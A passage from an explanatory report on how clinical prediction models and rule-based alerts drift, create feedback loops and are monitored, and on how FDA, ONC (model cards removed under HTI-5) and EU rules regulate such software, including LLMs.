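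Slower changes are harder to notice. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a learned score to predict which of its more than five million primary care patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested the version fitted to 2016 records. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for end-of-2016 scores to 14.3% for end-of-2020 scores. Nearly all of the fall came after 2018. The AUROC stayed stable, so staff who monitored only AUROC would have missed the change.

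The published figures suggest that the fall occurred because deaths and hospital admissions became less common. The score flags a fixed tenth of patients, and in both years that tenth included about 48% of those who later died or entered hospital. But the share of all patients with either outcome dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. Since 48% of 3.0% is about 1.4% of all patients, only about 14% of the flagged tenth could be true positives. The model therefore ranked patients about as well as before. Consistent with this, the fall was just as large when Kolla and colleagues refitted the model without the inputs that had changed most.

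People avoided hospitals during the pandemic, so fewer admissions don't necessarily mean that patients were healthier. Some who would have been admitted in 2016 probably stayed at home. In that case, the label had become a worse measure of illness, and some of the "false positives" were patients who needed care.

### When a successful alert looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. Only the other 20 deteriorate, so the model's measured positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%, although its predictions are as good as before.

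If the hospital has 1,000 patients and ten of those without an alert also deteriorate, the figures are:

| | Doctors don't see the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Negative predictive value doesn't change when alerts affect treatment, because it is calculated only from patients without an alert. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) prove in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this holds whenever a model affects treatment only through its alerts. In their simulations, an effective alert that raised the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points distorted measured sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, in relative terms.

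A hospital might abandon a useful model because of such figures, but retraining it on the new records could be worse. The new version would predict a 20% risk for patients like these, and if the hospital treats only patients above 30%, they would stop getting the treatment that had lowered their risk. The same problem arose with asthma in the pneumonia data, except that here the original model's predictions prompted the treatment.

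A written rule can also look less useful because it works. If warnings about combining warfarin and aspirin prevent bleeds, the patients they cover will bleed less often, and the combination will look safer than it is. But a rule changes only when someone edits it, and that person can consider why bleeds became rarer.

### When withheld treatment confirms a prediction

Acting on a model's predictions can also make them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts early death for those with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than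 slow-growing ones, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients with each type of tumour:

| | Alive at 6 months, slow tumour | Alive at 6 months, fast tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC improves because the deaths widen the gap between the two groups, which makes their patients easier to rank correctly. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would think the launch had gone well.

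For a simple case with two groups of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC can't fall in this situation if doctors used to treat everyone, now treat only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment harms neither group. If doctors didn't treat everyone before, a rising AUROC can mean that the model helped. A hospital therefore can't interpret a change in AUROC without knowing whom it treated before, whom it treats now and whether the outcome is one that doctors want.

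They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it changes treatment, the change had no effect on the predicted outcome. If it had prevented deaths, for instance, the death rate would have fallen below the prediction. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far, because a model could spare patients the side effects of a treatment that doesn't help them, while survival stayed the same and the predictions stayed calibrated.

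Retraining can strengthen a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The developers retrain the model on these deaths, and the estimate falls to 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will never show the improvement, because none of these patients receives ECMO. A written rule that excluded the same patients would hide the improvement in the same way, but the people who wrote it could revise it using results from hospitals that still give such patients ECMO.

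### Monitoring when advice changes outcomes

Hospitals can start checking inputs immediately because they don't have to wait for patient outcomes. Staff can track how many laboratory results are missing or whether patients' average age has changed. They can also count alerts, which is how the Boston team found the fault in the lead rule. These checks work for both kinds of system, but a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the advice got worse. In the VA study, for example, 19 inputs changed markedly but didn't seem to explain the fall in predictive value.

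When a model runs silently, as Mass General Brigham's sepsis model did, its advice doesn't alter patients' outcomes. Silent running also reveals problems that tests on stored records miss. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent test of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on stored records, partly because some data that appeared available in those records weren't available live. But silent running tests a model before launch, and if doctors are still acting on an older version, that version's alerts will affect the new version's results.

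Once a score is in use, a hospital can withhold it for a random group of patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, propose retraining models only on such a group. The group must be large enough to produce a good updated model, but small enough that few patients miss the benefit of the score. They prove that with a suitable group size, total costs grow no faster than in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would mean about four times the total cost, so the method suits large health systems best.

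*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a score safely requires recent data from patients treated without it. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding the score may put patients at risk once it has become part of standard care. This objection is strongest for a score that trials have shown to save lives. Few scores have such evidence, and for the others, a group treated without the score would also help to show whether it benefits anyone.

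Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back:

corrected predictive value = measured predictive value + (outcomes prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the example above, this gives 20% + 20/100 = 40%. The number of cases the alerts prevented is hard to estimate, because treated and untreated patients may differ in ways that the records don't capture. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit sepsis models that update their scores throughout a stay.

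Evaluators can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is a predicted risk of 30%, someone at 31% should be much like someone at 29%, but only the first triggers an alert. A difference in outcomes between the two groups is therefore good evidence of the alert's effect, at least for patients near the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that keep learning. The usual version assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which is false if each patient's outcome changes the model that scores the next. The extension has so far been tried in simulations of a heart disease model.

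### Repairing a rule and retraining a model

The amiodarone rule needed only the new drug code. The repair didn't alter advice about any other drug, and testers could check it with a few made-up patients. Finding the cause of a fault can take longer, as it did for the antiplatelet alert. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author test each change, and that staff retest existing rules after every major upgrade. They also recommend software that identifies which rules a code change will affect, which could have prevented the amiodarone rule from failing.

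A learned model has no equivalent line to correct, unless the fault is in how it receives data. If its risks are uniformly too high or too low, developers can *recalibrate* it, which adjusts the final numbers without changing the weights. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and full retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order, so it couldn't have helped the VA, which flags the top tenth whatever their actual risks.

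Frequent retraining can keep predictions accurate. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulates different retraining schedules on several years of real records. With weekly retraining, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.2 without retraining. But the simulated model didn't influence care. If doctors acted on its predictions, weekly retraining could also train it on the effects of those predictions.

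Retraining a model can change its advice for every patient, including those for whom the old version worked well, so earlier tests no longer apply. The second Epic sepsis model, for instance, needed a new round of validation at several health systems. A hospital that retrains weekly can't repeat such a study each time, so it has to rely on automatic checks. Rules are therefore much easier to repair once someone has found the fault. This advantage is smaller for large sets of rules that share codes and services, and it disappears if the medical knowledge behind a rule is wrong, because correcting the rule then also requires new evidence.

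### Who monitors now

Much monitoring still depends on staff complaints, as it did in Michigan and Boston. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring. Okunola also writes that American and European regulators encourage routine monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

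Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported on 18 November that the FDA has contracted ECRI, an American nonprofit, to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said it was looking for hospitals to take part, but did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any participants. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has received the first reports. Such a network can collect complaints from many hospitals, but it is unlikely to detect an alert that silently stopped.

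Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide before launch who has the authority to switch a system off. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. A hospital that hasn't assigned this authority could take longer, even if its staff notice the problem on the first day.

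## What regulators require makers to show

Hospitals can test a system much better if its maker tells them which patients' data it was trained on and how it performed on those patients. American law mostly requires such evidence only for software that counts as a medical device, and the FDA doesn't review other software. The maker of an AI device usually has to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and very few of these products are linked to a trial that measured patients' health.

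Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, CDS software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria, none of which mentions rules or machine learning. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets each criterion and gives dozens of examples. The current version, dated 29 January, isn't binding, but it shows makers which products the agency intends to regulate.

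### The first three criteria

The first criterion excludes software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor, or a pattern, which the FDA interprets as repeated measurements of a signal. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. Networks that analyse medical images always fail this criterion, however well their makers explain them.

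Under the second criterion, the software must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or guidelines and published studies, and accepted sources must support that information's relevance to the patient's care. A program that estimates heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid regulation, but not if it also uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. This restricts learned systems more than written rules, because a model can learn predictors that no guideline mentions.

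The third criterion requires the software to support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Drug-interaction warnings and alerts about duplicate tests meet this criterion, but software that advises patients does not. The FDA generally holds that software meets it by offering a list of options, but not by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. It could reverse that policy without a change in the law.

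These examples from the guidance fall on either side of the line:

| Issue | FDA doesn't enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Uses past mammogram results, family history and a gene test to suggest more frequent screening | Finds and highlights abnormalities in an image |
| Signals | Uses laboratory glucose results to list next steps in pre-diabetes | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor to detect low blood sugar |
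| Urgency | Predicts future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Single recommendation | Suggests one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Recommends an antidote for patients at high risk of digoxin poisoning |

The FDA can regulate one written rule about digoxin and leave another unregulated. Columbia-Presbyterian's rule warned doctors who ordered digoxin for a patient with low potassium, and the FDA lists a nearly identical alert as unregulated. The antidote program is a regulated device because it directs a specific treatment in an emergency.

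Some cases are harder to classify. Software that uses a lung patient's daily step count to list follow-up options can stay unregulated, but software that uses a heart patient's daily pulse and oxygen level to predict a hospital admission is a device, because the FDA considers the prediction a specific output that supports urgent decisions. Yet software that predicts death within 90 days of a lung transplant is unregulated, since doctors would use the prediction for planning.

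The FDA treats sepsis alarms as medical devices because clinicians in an emergency are unlikely to have time to review the advice, and because automation bias increases when they have to act quickly. The agency's description covers learned scores like Epic's, and it would also cover an alert based on qSOFA, the three-item score in the SCREEN trial. The argument about time is weak for such a short rule, since a nurse can check three items in seconds.

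### What a clinician can review

The fourth criterion has the most effect on learned systems that use ordinary patient records. The maker must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that makers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
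- the inputs it needs, with their relevance and the required data quality;
- a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

A rule that cites a guideline meets this criterion easily. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's data match their criteria and reports whether any expected information was missing. A doctor can check those criteria against the patient and reject a treatment that doesn't fit. The rule language in the NICE project treated every missing fact as false, so it would need an extra warning to show that information was missing.

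A recommendation can meet the criterion without being good advice. For example, one based on expert opinion can pass as long as the doctor can see what it is based on. The doctor then has to decide how much weight to give it.

Learned systems can also pass. The FDA gives an example of one that doesn't, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and described its purpose, users and outputs. The program fails for three reasons:

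- The doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
- The maker doesn't give details such as whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- The program doesn't show which variables most influenced its recommendation.

The maker could fix all three faults by disclosing more, and the FDA does not object to the program's being learned. But most of the disclosures the FDA recommends would show a doctor how the model performed on other patients. Only the information about the individual patient bears directly on why the model gave this advice.

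Suppose the maker of the 1990s pneumonia model disclosed that it was a logistic regression and described the training and test patients. An expert could use this information to judge the test, but wouldn't learn from it that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. A doctor would discover that only if the screen listed asthma among the reasons for a patient's low risk score.

The maker can list the influential variables in a logistic regression directly from its weights, but for a neural network has to use a less reliable post hoc method such as SHAP. For a model that nobody can interpret, meeting the fourth criterion therefore mostly means showing the doctor a track record, plus an approximate list of influential variables.

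A defender of the FDA could reply with London's argument that a good track record is enough to justify a decision. In another of the FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs by their results in published studies, gives the doctor the full reports, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Nobody would object that the doctor is relying only on results.

However, those studies are evidence about the drugs, and the doctor can read them and disagree with the ranking. A validation study of a learned model shows how often its advice was right, but not why it put one option first for this patient. The FDA is also stricter about software that relies on published studies than about learned models. A program that ranks depression treatments fails partly because it doesn't provide the full study reports. For a learned model, the agency recommends only a description of the training data.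 A doctor couldn't review 100,000 cases even if the maker provided them.

The maker's account of the track record may also be too favourable, as Epic's figure for its end-of-life tool was. If a maker keeps a tool like this outside device regulation by disclosing enough about the software, the FDA doesn't check the figure before doctors see it. This exemption makes sense for written rules, because doctors can use the disclosure to check the rules. If the model is unreadable, though, doctors lose the FDA's check and can't do an equally good one themselves.

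### A label for predictive tools

A second set of federal rules did treat knowledge-based and learned systems differently. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had certified software, according to survey figures in the Federal Register (2025).

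ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, distinguished "evidence-based" decision support from "predictive" decision support. It defined a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. This definition is almost the same as that of a learned system. A points score with weights fitted to patients' records would probably count as predictive, even if a doctor can add it up on paper.

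Certified software already had to show who developed a piece of decision support, who funded it, which publication it relied on and when its developer last revised it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what the rule added, including whether the tool uses demographic data or information about a patient's social circumstances. For predictive tools, the full list, which people in the field call a *model card*, had 31 items. Developers had to describe the output, the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and the training and test data. They also had to give the tool's known risks, validation results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains.

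The requirement took effect at the start of 2025. The software had to give users access to the information in plain language. Developers also had to assess and manage the risks of their predictive tools.

With this information, which the FDA's criteria don't guarantee, a hospital could compare the training patients with its own before installing a tool, and later compare the tool's performance with the developer's figures. The hospital got the information whether or not the tool counted as a device. But the card contained the developer's own results, so it couldn't replace a local test.

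### The removal of the label

ONC abolished the model card requirement in its final HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026, after proposing to do so in December 2025. The change takes effect on 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display or update the card, and that certification will no longer include checks on how they manage risks and monitor models for declining performance. Developers can still publish the information voluntarily.

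ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes its general aims as reducing burdens on developers, offering flexibility and supporting innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's more specific reasons for dropping the cards were that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC also said that it hadn't seen benefits that justified the cost, and that the requirement affected a fairly small group of developers, according to Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026).

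The lack of visible benefits is weak evidence, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it. Hospitals often take longer than that to choose and install software. The law firm Reed Smith reports that when ONC made the proposal, it cited both the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely at a 7% discount rate. This estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. If they affected only a small group of developers, their share of the savings may be modest.

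A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters answered ONC's point about clinicians by saying that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This objection is strong because a committee deciding whether to install a model has reason to read about its training data, even though a doctor on a night shift does not. The California Attorney General (2026) also noted in a letter to ONC that HTI-1 had introduced the cards when automated tools trained on health records were becoming more common.

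ONC accepted a similar argument about privacy and security. It had proposed removing all 13 criteria in that area, but healthcare providers objected that they would have to check for the features themselves. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they have little power to negotiate such terms into a contract. ONC kept the criteria. Gayed defends treating security differently from AI by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, while how vendors should explain their AI can be left to the market. But a small hospital also can't easily verify what data a model was trained on. It will now have to request that information in its purchase contract, and a large vendor may refuse.

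ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety also leaves a gap, since many tools in health records aren't regulated as devices. Some of their makers still have a reason to disclose their methods, data and validation results, because the FDA recommends it for meeting the fourth criterion. But the recommendation doesn't cover who funded a tool or how its maker will monitor it after sale.

### Generative AI and the four criteria

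The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate generative AI, including LLMs. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper inviting comments on the technology's "unique risks" and its potential for patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The discussion paper doesn't change the rules, so the four criteria still apply to an LLM that advises doctors.

An LLM could meet the first three criteria. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results into a list of possible diagnoses for a doctor to review. Its example doesn't specify how the software produces the list, so it could describe either DXplain or a chatbot. But in another example, the FDA treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. That could cover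 a model trained on trillions of words from the internet.

The fourth criterion is also hard for an LLM to meet. The FDA wants makers to identify the required inputs, but a doctor can type anything into a chatbot. It also wants validation results for the intended use, and an LLM that does well on one task may do badly on another. The model's written reasons don't solve the problem, because they aren't a record of its computation.

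An LLM's advice is easier to review if the software retrieves and displays the guideline passage behind it, because the doctor can check whether the passage supports the advice, much as with a written rule. This works only if the software found the right passage and the doctor reads it. A maker could test both conditions fairly well for a tool that answers questions from a single guideline, but testing them for a general chatbot would be much harder.

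### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that makers intend for a medical purpose, with no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products against the regulation. Some older products can stay on the market under transitional rules until the end of 2028.

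The EU and the United States therefore treat drug-interaction alerts differently. In 2017, under the previous European law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA lists interaction alerts among its examples of unregulated software. European makers have to evaluate clinical evidence for both written rules and learned models, and keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale.

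The EU's AI Act (2024) adds requirements for AI systems. It comes closer than the device rules to separating learned systems from knowledge-based ones, but it groups some knowledge-based systems with the learned ones. The act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but includes machine learning and systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A single IF-THEN alert is therefore probably not AI under the act, while a program like MYCIN, which chains hundreds of rules together, probably is.

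An AI system that is a medical device and needs a notified body's certificate counts as "high-risk". Its maker must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients. The maker must also document the system, state its accuracy, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it, which includes helping users stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such systems must, among other duties, monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them.

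Under the act as passed in 2024, these requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest, to give standards bodies more time to write the technical standards that makers can follow to comply.
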